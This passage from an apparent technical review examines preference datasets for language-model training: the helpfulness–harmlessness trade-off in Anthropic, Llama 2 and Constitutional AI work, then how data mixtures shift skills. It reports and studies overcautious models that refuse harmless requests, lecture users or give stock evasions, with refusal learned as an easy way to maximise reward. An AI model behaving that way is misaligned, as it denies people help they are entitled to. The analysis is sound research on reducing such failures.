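of all comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones has to apply one rule to all of them. It will favour forthcoming responses until harmlessness data reaches about 55% of the mixture, and guarded responses after that. Either way, it will do badly on one of the two tests. A reward model that can distinguish them can use a different rule for each, and reach 80% and 75% with almost any mixture.

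The average accuracy of the larger reward models rose steeply once the mixture included a little of both helpful and harmless data, then stayed nearly flat. The accuracy of the smaller models changed more gradually and peaked more clearly at mixtures in the middle of the range. Bai and colleagues suggest that reward models may first identify the kind of conversation and then score it accordingly, and that larger models do this better.

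Developers can also keep all the data and change how much each kind counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

For example, if a dataset has two helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 increases harmlessness's share of the total weight from 33% to 83%. In Anthropic's test, the same change in $\lambda$ reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model, but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

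### Why the chat models refused too much

The policies became too cautious even though the reward models were accurate. Many of Anthropic's early policies gave stock responses, such as the advice to seek therapy mentioned earlier, to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues found that the policy's reward scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the extreme upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. This suggests that over-optimization affected only harmlessness.

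Refusing is easier to learn than helping. The policy can score well on a red-teaming prompt just by detecting that the request is dangerous and replying that it can't answer. A helpful reply requires different knowledge for almost every prompt. Reinforcement learning can therefore make refusals common long before it makes helpful answers much better.

The harmlessness data also contained few responses better than a refusal, partly because workers had continued each conversation from the more harmful response. Suppose a user wants to slash a noisy neighbour's tyres. A good reply might explain the likely consequences and suggest ways to settle the dispute. The researchers called a model that could give such replies a "hostage negotiator". If the worker sees only a refusal and instructions for slashing the tyres, the refusal becomes the chosen response, and the data include no example of a better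 reply.

Collecting more of the same comparisons wouldn't have solved this, since a plain refusal was already the least harmful response available. Anthropic partly addressed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. This trains the policy more on requests where a refusal scores badly, but it doesn't change the reward model or teach the policy a better way to decline.

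Some of the caution remained in the final model. Bai and colleagues sampled 17 answers to each of a standard set of sensitive questions and published the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Asked who the most beautiful person is, the model said it had no criteria for deciding. Asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then explained US law. But it gave a direct and sensible answer when asked whether people with mental illness are "crazy". The researchers could produce models that avoided nearly every sensitive subject or models that nearly always engaged, depending on how hard they optimized for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

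When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained only on helpfulness data to models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. But the helpfulness-only models were much easier to provoke into harmful responses. The helpfulness ranking reversed in a test on conversations by professional writers, where crowdworkers preferred the mixed model's replies to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only model. Bai and colleagues think this happened because the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' usual conversations, which would mean that the effect of harmlessness data on helpfulness depends partly on what people ask.

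### Detecting harmful requests without training on them

Another option is to train only on helpfulness data and use a separate detector to block harmful requests. Bai and colleagues tested a detector that measured how far a language model's internal activations for a prompt were from those for typical helpfulness prompts. With the best model, a random held-out red-teaming prompt was further away than a random held-out helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful prompts raised this to 94%.

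Even a fairly accurate detector can block mostly legitimate requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the detector blocks 90% of those but also 10% of legitimate requests. Of every 10,000 requests, it will block 90 harmful and 990 legitimate ones, so about 92% of blocked requests will be legitimate. A detector trained without harmful examples also measures how unusual a request is, not how dangerous, so it may block unusual requests that are harmless.

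### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta handled the conflict by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, its term for harmlessness. Touvron and colleagues argued that a single reward model would have to distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better response. They experimented with different mixtures and settled on these:

| Reward model | Main data | Added data |
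|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | All of Meta's helpfulness data | Equal parts of Meta's safety data and public datasets |
| Safety | All of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data | Helpfulness data from Meta and public datasets, making up 10% of the mixture |

The 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful when both responses were safe. A reward model that learned only to recognise unsafe responses would have little basis for choosing between two safe ones. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs in Meta's safety data, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the chosen response was safe in the other 18%.

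Meta then measured how often each reward model picked the right response:

| Test data | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness data | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta's safety data | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Both of Meta's reward models stayed above chance on the other kind of data, unlike Anthropic's reward models trained on one kind alone. This makes sense because Meta's were both trained on some of each. The helpfulness model was almost as good as the safety model at judging safety, but the safety model was much worse at judging helpfulness. We can't tell how much Meta gained by using two models without comparing them to a single one trained on all the data.

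During RLHF, a rule decided which score to use. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score was

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. It then rescaled the combined score before using it for training.

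Two of Meta's examples show the rule's effect. An explanation of how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.21 if the prompt is tagged. Otherwise the reward is 0.98, because the safety score is above the threshold. In the other example, a refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.95 if the prompt is tagged.

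The threshold of 0.15 caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. An unsafe response to an untagged prompt could therefore still be rewarded for its helpfulness. The tags create the opposite risk, that the model learns to refuse harmless questions. The helpfulness score doesn't count on a tagged prompt, so if Meta tagged a harmless question by mistake, only the small share of helpfulness data in the safety reward model's training would discourage a refusal.

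### Adding safety data to Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues at Meta also tested how the amount of safety data affects the chat model. They trained six models on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose considerably and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

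Even the last of these models had only 10% safety data in its mixture. Anthropic's experiment varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% and removed helpfulness data to make room for it, whereas Meta removed none. Touvron and colleagues suggest that helpfulness did not decline because Meta already had enough helpfulness data. The result therefore supports adding a small share of safety data to a large helpfulness dataset, but not a larger share.

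It is also unclear what kind of training Meta tested. The paper presents the experiment as a test of safety data in RLHF, but for the training recipe it refers to its section on supervised fine-tuning and says that Meta fine-tuned the pretrained model for two epochs. The effects may therefore come from imitating safe responses rather than from learning from comparisons. Meta's own reward models also provided the scores. It is somewhat reassuring that, in a separate check, these scores generally rose with human ratings of quality, but the reward models could still miss problems that people would notice.

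One such problem was false refusal. While chatting with the models, Touvron and colleagues noticed that those trained on more safety data had become more conservative, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals. They counted only refusals based on irrelevant safety concerns, not those where the model couldn't do what the user asked. They tested the models on Meta's helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet.

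| Test prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness prompts | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| Borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

Refusal rates rose with the share of safety data. On the helpfulness prompts, refusals rose from one to eight in an implied test set of roughly 16,000. That is too few to noticeably change an average score, so the average could stay steady even though the model behaved much worse on the borderline prompts, where refusals rose from about 32 to about 57.

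The 15% rate presumably belongs to the model with no safety data. If so, more than half of the final model's false refusals on borderline prompts may have had a cause other than the safety data, such as refusals in the helpfulness data or mistakes by the classifier.

How much the increase matters depends on how often users send borderline requests. If one request in a thousand is borderline, a rise of 12 percentage points adds one false refusal for about every 8,300 requests. A pest-control company whose customers often ask about poison and killing would see false refusals far more frequently.

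Meta published some individual responses with their scores. In one prompt, a user preparing for a comedy roast asked for "hilariously spicy" jokes. In another, the user asked the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, then suggested going for a slice after work.

| Share of the safety data used | Share of the whole mixture | Roast: safety | Roast: helpfulness | Pizza: safety | Pizza: helpfulness |
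|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 2.7% | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

With 25% of the safety data, the model objected to the roast but still offered some milder jokes. With 50%, it offered none. The pizza conversation went well until the model was trained on all the safety data. It then turned down the invitation and lectured the user about the word "abomination". These are single responses that Meta chose as illustrations, so they don't show how much safety data it usually takes to cause such changes.

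A third example shows that a safety score can rise for the wrong reason. A user asked what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The models with little or no safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Asian dish. The model with all the safety data gave a false refusal instead, warning against sexual activity with a pan, and the safety reward model scored this response 0.92.

Meta had more success when it limited a safety method to adversarial prompts. It put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of each prompt, had the model respond, and then fine-tuned the model on the prompt and response with the instruction removed. Using this method on ordinary prompts made answers worse and caused more false refusals. Even on adversarial prompts, Meta kept the new response only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

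### What is in the harmlessness data?

Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the chosen responses in Anthropic's harmlessness data, a random tenth of the total, and sorted them into three categories:

| Category | Share | What the chosen response does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to understand, repeats the question, asks for more information or makes no sense |
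| Harmful | 43.7% | Goes along with the request or expresses harmful opinions |

The harmful responses were chosen only because the alternatives were worse, and a reward model can still learn something useful from such pairs. The unhelpful responses are more likely to cause false refusals, since the reward model learns from them that failing to understand a question is better than answering it.

Some of the prompts weren't dangerous. One worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forwards. If the chosen response to such a question is evasive, the comparison directly rewards a false refusal.

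The two parts of the dataset also cover different subjects. The helpfulness conversations are often about cooking, history or holidays, and the harmlessness conversations are often about piracy, relationships or alcohol. An automatic analysis found only one topic in both parts, general talk between a person and an assistant. A reward model can therefore distinguish the two parts by subject without learning to recognise harm. Such a model would fit Bai and colleagues' description of a reward model that classifies first and scores second, but it would penalise a helpful answer to an innocent question about wine.

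To see how the dataset affects models trained on it, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 words for groups of people, such as "Muslim" or "young". They fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses and then used DPO. They tested the models on XSTest, which contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, as well as some unsafe prompts.

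| Starting model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
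| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Almost all the refusals, both right and wrong, came from adding the harmlessness data. The refusal rates probably don't apply to larger models, which are better at telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the count may include responses where the model apologised for not understanding.

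Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues took XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination and rewrote each one once for each of 50 group terms. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data, so a model can lower its loss by associating certain groups with harm.

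Filtering out these words reduced refusals of safe prompts for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But on XSTest as a whole, it didn't make the models better at distinguishing safe prompts from unsafe ones. GPT-2's refusals fell by 11 percentage points on safe prompts and 12 on unsafe ones. Filtering also made the dataset smaller and may have changed its balance of helpfulness and harmlessness data, which could explain some of the overall drop in refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues used the filtered version only to study the effect of these words and don't recommend it as an improved dataset.

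### Replacing the human harmlessness labels

Later in 2022, in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic kept the human labels for helpfulness but had a language model label harmlessness, following 16 short written principles. Under one principle, the model picks the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

The researchers first had a helpful chat model answer a red-teaming prompt, criticise its own answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrite it. For example, the model might replace instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi with an explanation of why this invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeated these steps to produce four revisions per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

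The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt. Another language model used one of the principles to judge which was better. Its labels were probabilities, such as 80% for response A. The final mixture had 182,831 of these AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. Harmlessness data made up 57% of the mixture, compared with about 27% of Anthropic's earlier dataset.

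Bai, Kadavath and colleagues report that the resulting policies were virtually never evasive, even with this much harmlessness data. The policies explained their objections to harmful requests, and crowdworkers found them less harmful than earlier models at the same level of helpfulness. The earlier models could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message, which the researchers attributed to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses.

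Crowdworkers in the new evaluation were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who provided the older human labels didn't have this instruction, so models trained on those labels were at a disadvantage. Their harmlessness ratings fell late in training, probably because they had become more evasive. Another measure used a model trained to predict how successful people thought their attacks had been. On that measure, policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness did become less harmful during training.

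Besides changing who provided the labels, the experiment started the new policies from a model that had already learned to explain its objections and used that model to write the responses being compared. The judge could therefore often choose between two explanations, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had usually chosen between weaker responses. Human labels for the new pairs might have had a similar effect.

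Policies trained for too long on AI labels became overly harsh or ended most replies to red-teaming prompts with stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles instead of one.

Less confident labels helped too. When the judge reasoned in writing before deciding, it was almost certain of nearly every choice. The researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the policies learned to give more extreme responses. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. The limit therefore kept the better response's score higher but greatly reduced the reward for exaggerating what the judge preferred.

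### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Chehbouni and colleagues found that half of the 100 papers they surveyed mention the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as a consequence of making models safer. They argue that much of the trade-off comes from oversimplified aims and poor data. Bai and colleagues also blamed some of it on their data but expected a real conflict to remain.

Some requests do force a choice. Someone who asks how to open a locked car may be the owner or a thief, and the policy sees the same words from both. Suppose a share $p$ of the people asking are thieves, an answer is worth $b$ to an owner, and answering a thief does harm $c$. Answering is better on average only if

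$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c$$

If 2% of the users asking are thieves, the policy should answer unless the harm of helping a thief is at least 49 times the benefit of helping an honest user. Better preference data could help it estimate these quantities, but any fixed answer will still be wrong for some users.

A request for a Christmas crack recipe doesn't create this conflict, because the helpful answer is also harmless. Most of the false refusals that Meta and Chehbouni et al. measured are of this kind. The model mistakes what the user wants, and a developer can reduce these mistakes without accepting more harm. The results from *Constitutional AI* also suggest that Anthropic's earlier models could have been less harmful without being less helpful.

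## How do subjects and sources in the mixture change a model's skills?

Adding a new subject or source to a preference dataset often does no harm, and it can improve some skills a lot. But the skills that improve aren't always the ones the new data covers. In several experiments, extra coding or mathematics data left a model's coding or mathematics scores unchanged or lowered them.

Early projects saw little harm from mixing preference data. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of summaries together with their helpfulness and harmlessness data, and saw no loss on either task. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm to Llama 2's reward models when they included public datasets. Both findings concern reward models, which can often infer the task from the prompt.

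Mixing preference datasets may improve a reward model without improving the chat model trained with it. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of six datasets, including UltraFeedback. The mixture raised the reward model's score on RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8. But when they used each reward model for PPO, the chat model's average score was 62.2 with UltraFeedback alone and 61.6 with the mixture.

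With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the mixture lowered the average from 62.8 to 61.8. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 58.0% to 51.5%, even though the mixture included PRM800k, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The mixture did help with open-ended answers, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.7% to 31.6%.

### Fourteen datasets, one starting model

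Ivison and colleagues also used DPO to train the same model on each of 14 preference datasets. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning only, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks in six areas. These are the scores for eight of the datasets:

| Training data | Comparisons | Average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Following instructions |
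|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
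| PRM800k | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

The average also includes factual knowledge, which stayed within a point of the starting score for every dataset. Truthfulness improved by up to 12.7 points and instruction following by up to 8.6, while coding improved by at most 1.5. This suggests preference data is better at changing how a model answers than at teaching it new facts.

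UltraFeedback's advantage wasn't due to its size. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 comparisons and trained again, and UltraFeedback still averaged 61.0, compared with 58.4 for Nectar, 57.8 for HH-RLHF and 56.7 for StackExchange. The truthfulness score of the model trained on StackExchange fell from 67.4 to 56.2, so the earlier improvement in truthfulness seems to have required a lot of data.

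The labelling method also made a small difference. One version of UltraFeedback ranks responses by a single overall score from GPT-4, and the other by the average of separate scores for different qualities. The version with separate scores led to an average of 61.0, and the version with the overall score led to 60.3.

Training on StackExchange lowered the coding score by 5.5 points, even though many of its users ask about programming. The training method may explain part of the drop. On the smaller version, the coding score was 42.4 with DPO and 46.4 with PPO, the latter slightly above the starting model. This may be because only DPO trains the policy on the forum posts themselves.

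UltraFeedback draws its prompts from several older datasets, so Ivison and colleagues also trained on one source at a time. ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction following (50.3) but the worst safety (87.5), and UltraChat prompts gave the best reasoning (50.6). No single source averaged more than 58.9. The full dataset had a higher average, but it was also larger.

Prompts from TruthfulQA, the benchmark used to measure truthfulness, produced the lowest truthfulness score of any source. The score was 55.7, below the starting model's 56.6. Training on the right subject wasn't enough to improve truthfulness, possibly because TruthfulQA's 817 questions provided too little data.

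### What five popular datasets contain

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five datasets and examines their contents. The datasets are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs, TuluDPO (the large mixture made for Tülu 3) and ORPO (a smaller mixture of open datasets, named after a training method).

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled each prompt by subject, difficulty, clarity, language and safety. A separate reward model scored the two responses in each pair. In every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, it scored the rejected response higher in 20 to 30% of pairs. Some of these pairs are probably mislabelled, but in others the reward model may have been wrong. Its training data included UltraFeedback, so its scores weren't a fully independent check on that dataset.

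The researchers then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each dataset. Both had already had the same supervised fine-tuning. The next table compares their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, with the approximate number of mathematics pairs in each dataset, calculated from the published shares:

| Training data | Mathematics pairs | Llama | Qwen |
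|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.1 | 36.2 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0 | 15.1 | 36.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 350 | 14.9 | 37.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,200 | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| ORPO | 12,800 | 20.4 | 41.9 |
| TuluDPO | 45,600 | 22.7 | 43.1 |

ORPO has a larger share of mathematics than TuluDPO (29% versus 17%) but less than a third as many mathematics pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of pairs matters more than the share. But UltraFeedback raised Llama's score by 6.7 points with only about 2,200 mathematics pairs, and a dataset with no mathematics pairs raised it by 3.0. Part of the improvement may therefore come from general habits, such as working through a problem or presenting the answer in the expected form.

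The models also received very different amounts of training. Each model made one pass through its dataset in batches of 128, so it received about 2,130 updates on TuluDPO but only 83 on HelpSteer2. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a dataset's content from the effect of longer training.

### How UltraMix was built

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a new mixture, UltraMix. They kept a pair if its prompt was clear and not very easy, and if the reward model also preferred the chosen response. They then dropped the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs they dropped the lowest 80%, so that code wouldn't dominate the mixture. Removing duplicate prompts left 170,000 pairs.

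This first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following. The researchers added 17,000 more pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and code, and then 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, with a lower standard for the clarity of the prompt. Here are the average scores on 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Pairs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 |
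| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| TuluDPO, only pairs whose label the reward model agreed with | About 190,000 to 220,000 | 54.9 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version also beat TuluDPO on six other models, by between 1.1 and 1.9 points, with 30% less data.

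UltraMix is largely a cleaned version of TuluDPO, which supplied 81% of its pairs. Removing the pairs with disputed labels from TuluDPO, without mixing in other data, gave between a third and a half of UltraMix's improvement. Filtering the combined datasets for disputed labels, with none of the other steps, gave scores of only 51.7 for Llama and 57.8 for Qwen. If the filter was the same in both cases, adding the other four datasets lowered the scores by about three points, so mixing can do harm when the proportions aren't controlled.

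Nearly every benchmark improved in the last step, which the researchers credit to the 3,000 added pairs. The improvement may also come partly from a change in responses. The published shares imply that this step removed about 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added nearly 12,000 from TuluDPO. Because the two datasets overlap, many of the pairs from TuluDPO could contain different responses to the same prompts.

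In the detailed breakdown, the combined share of mathematics and code stays at about 40%. If the earlier 17,000 pairs had all been in these subjects, it would have risen from 40% to about 45%. The second version's improvement is therefore weak evidence that adding more mathematics and code in particular helps.

### When more code data lowers code scores

*Olmo 3* tested proportions more directly. It started with 100,000 prompts spread almost evenly across subjects, then removed one subject at a time to see whether the model needed it. It also combined 50,000 prompts from this base with 50,000 from a single subject to see whether more of that subject would help.

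The second test changes the mixture drastically. If the base had ten equal subjects, for instance, the chosen subject would rise from 10% to 55% of the mixture and each of the others would fall from 10% to 5%.

Adding code prompts in this way lowered the model's code scores, possibly because the extra code replaced general prompts. General prompts also help a coding model, since programming tests require it to follow instructions and present its answer correctly, and prompts on many subjects can teach this.

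Another possible reason is that the extra code pairs taught the model a stronger model's style instead of the skill. This can happen when one response in a pair comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one.

Results from Code-Preference-Pairs support this second explanation. Each pair in the dataset contrasts a buggy program with a corrected one, and training on these pairs raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by about 12 points for both Llama and Qwen. The responses in a pair may therefore matter more than the subject of its prompt.

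RLHF also uses a mixture of prompts that the policy answers during training, and rebalancing that mixture had a similar result. Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 mathematics prompts and 20,000 code prompts to those from UltraFeedback, then randomly cut the total back to 60,908. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently.

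Training on a narrow set of prompts worked when the goal was to improve the score on a single test. Accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, rose from 46% to 62% when training used prompts from the benchmark's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Smaller reward models produced smaller gains, probably because they couldn't score answers well outside the subjects in their own training data.

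*Olmo 3* also capped the share of prompts from WildChat, the log of real ChatGPT conversations, at 35%. A cap like this keeps one plentiful source from crowding out the others, but it doesn't show which proportions are best.

### The same data on another model

A dataset can improve a skill in one model and damage it in another. Djuhera and colleagues used the same supervised fine-tuning data and DPO settings for Llama and Qwen, so these differences come mostly from the models themselves:

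| Training data | Test | Change for Llama | Change for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | −0.9 | +7.7 |
| ORPO | Following instructions | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Programming (HumanEval) | +12.8 | +11.9 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | School science questions (ARC-C) | −9.9 | +0.3 |

A developer who tested UltraFeedback only on Llama would conclude that it doesn't help models follow instructions. Qwen started lower than Llama on this test (68.1 versus 72.5), so it had a little more room to improve, but that hardly explains a difference of more than eight points.

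Pretraining probably affects how a model responds to preference data. If a model has already seen plenty of code, a small change may be enough for it to prefer correct programs. A model that has seen less code may have to change more, which can damage other skills. A learning rate that suits one model can also be too high for another. These explanations would fit the results for Code-Preference-Pairs, but the experiment doesn't test them.

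Gains in average score transfer between models more reliably than gains in individual skills. TuluDPO was the best of the five original datasets for all eight models, and UltraMix beat it on all of them. Curci and colleagues saw similar transfer with a mixture designed for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It raised the average score of a small Qwen 2 model by 3.2 points and that of a small Gemma 2 model by 3.8. But grade-school mathematics scores rose by 3.6 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma, while HumanEval scores rose by 1.2 and 6.7. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Qwen solved about two more and Gemma about eleven more.

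### Which tests decide the winner?

The best dataset also depends on how much each test counts. In the comparison of 14 datasets, the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes came second to last because of their low safety score. If we average only the other five areas, they come fourth.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena voters prefer more toxic responses. Voters may instead just prefer answers to refusals. One of the two safety tests measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests, so a model that rarely refuses will score badly on it. A developer with a separate safety system might still want the Arena data for its effect on instruction following.

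We can calculate how much weight would change the winner between TuluDPO and Code-Preference-Pairs. For Llama, Code-Preference-Pairs is 3.85 points ahead on the two coding tests and 5.07 behind on the other twelve. If coding counts for a share $w$ of the total, Code-Preference-Pairs wins when

$$3.85\,w > 5.07\,(1-w)$$

which means $w$ must be above 57%. For Qwen, it is 3.86 points ahead on coding and only 2.33 behind on the rest, so 38% is enough. Djuhera and colleagues gave all 14 tests equal weight, so coding counted for just 14%. If a developer instead gave coding half of the weight, TuluDPO would be better for Llama and Code-Preference-Pairs for Qwen.

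Judging a mixture on the same tests used to design it also makes it look better than it is. Djuhera and colleagues changed UltraMix after seeing where its first version scored badly, then reported the final version's scores on the same benchmarks. The results on six further models make it less likely that the improvement is specific to Llama and Qwen, but only new benchmarks could show whether the mixture fits the original ones too closely.

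### Choosing the proportions automatically

Much of the recent work on automatic mixing methods concerns pretraining. For example, *Olmix* (2026) studied how to set up these methods, using web text divided into 24 subjects. It trained 1-billion-parameter models and measured how well they predicted correct answers on 52 tasks.

Even an automatic method needs a rule for comparing mixtures. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) chose the pretraining mixture with the best average rank across several measures. Some rejected mixtures scored best on one measure but did worse on others. One of these, made up almost entirely of text from German PDFs, was competitive in English but much worse at predicting German text. Average rank favours balanced mixtures, but it ignores how large the gaps between scores are.

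*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) compared three ways to set the proportions for supervised fine-tuning:

- Give each subject a share in proportion to how much its data improves benchmark scores. If mathematics data adds six points, code three and chat one, the mixture is 60% mathematics, 30% code and 10% chat.
- Sort the examples into 5,000 groups by meaning, and give each subject a share in proportion to the number of groups it covers. A subject with many near-identical examples then gets a smaller share.
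- Remove examples with similar meanings before combining the subjects.

The same project found a trade-off between mathematics and coding skills. A model trained on data selected for mathematics scored 42.5% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 20.4% on a coding benchmark. Selecting data for code instead raised the coding score to 25.2% but lowered the AIME score to 28.3%. These models learned by imitating examples, so preference training might not produce the same trade-off.

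UltraMix's recipe partly automates the selection of preference data. It compares each subject's share after filtering with its share in the combined datasets. If the share of a subject related to instruction following has fallen too far, the recipe restores that subject's highest-scoring pairs. People still decide which subjects to protect and how far their shares can fall, and Djuhera and colleagues tried only a few settings.

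DPO also takes little enough compute that developers can test many mixtures directly. Djuhera and colleagues report that training the Llama model took 11 GPU hours on TuluDPO and eight on UltraMix. Pretraining researchers use small models to predict what will work for a large one because full-size runs take too much compute to repeat many times. For preference training at this scale, developers can often test mixtures on the actual model, which avoids the risk that the best mixture for a small model will be wrong for a larger one.

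### How much of each language?

Most of the five datasets are between 96% and 99% English, but about 12% of TuluDPO's pairs are in other languages, mainly French and German. Djuhera and colleagues ignored language when building UltraMix because their earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found no strong link between language and performance. But their benchmarks for UltraMix are in English, so they don't measure whether TuluDPO's roughly 33,000 non-English pairs help people who write in French or German.

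One obstacle is a lack of public data. *CAPO* (2025) notes that four earlier projects created multilingual preference datasets but did not release them. It built its own from machine translations that people had corrected, with the corrected version as the chosen response and the uncorrected one as the rejected response. It used 100 pairs for each of eight languages, all translated from English. The set is balanced across languages, but it teaches translation rather than how to chat in those languages.

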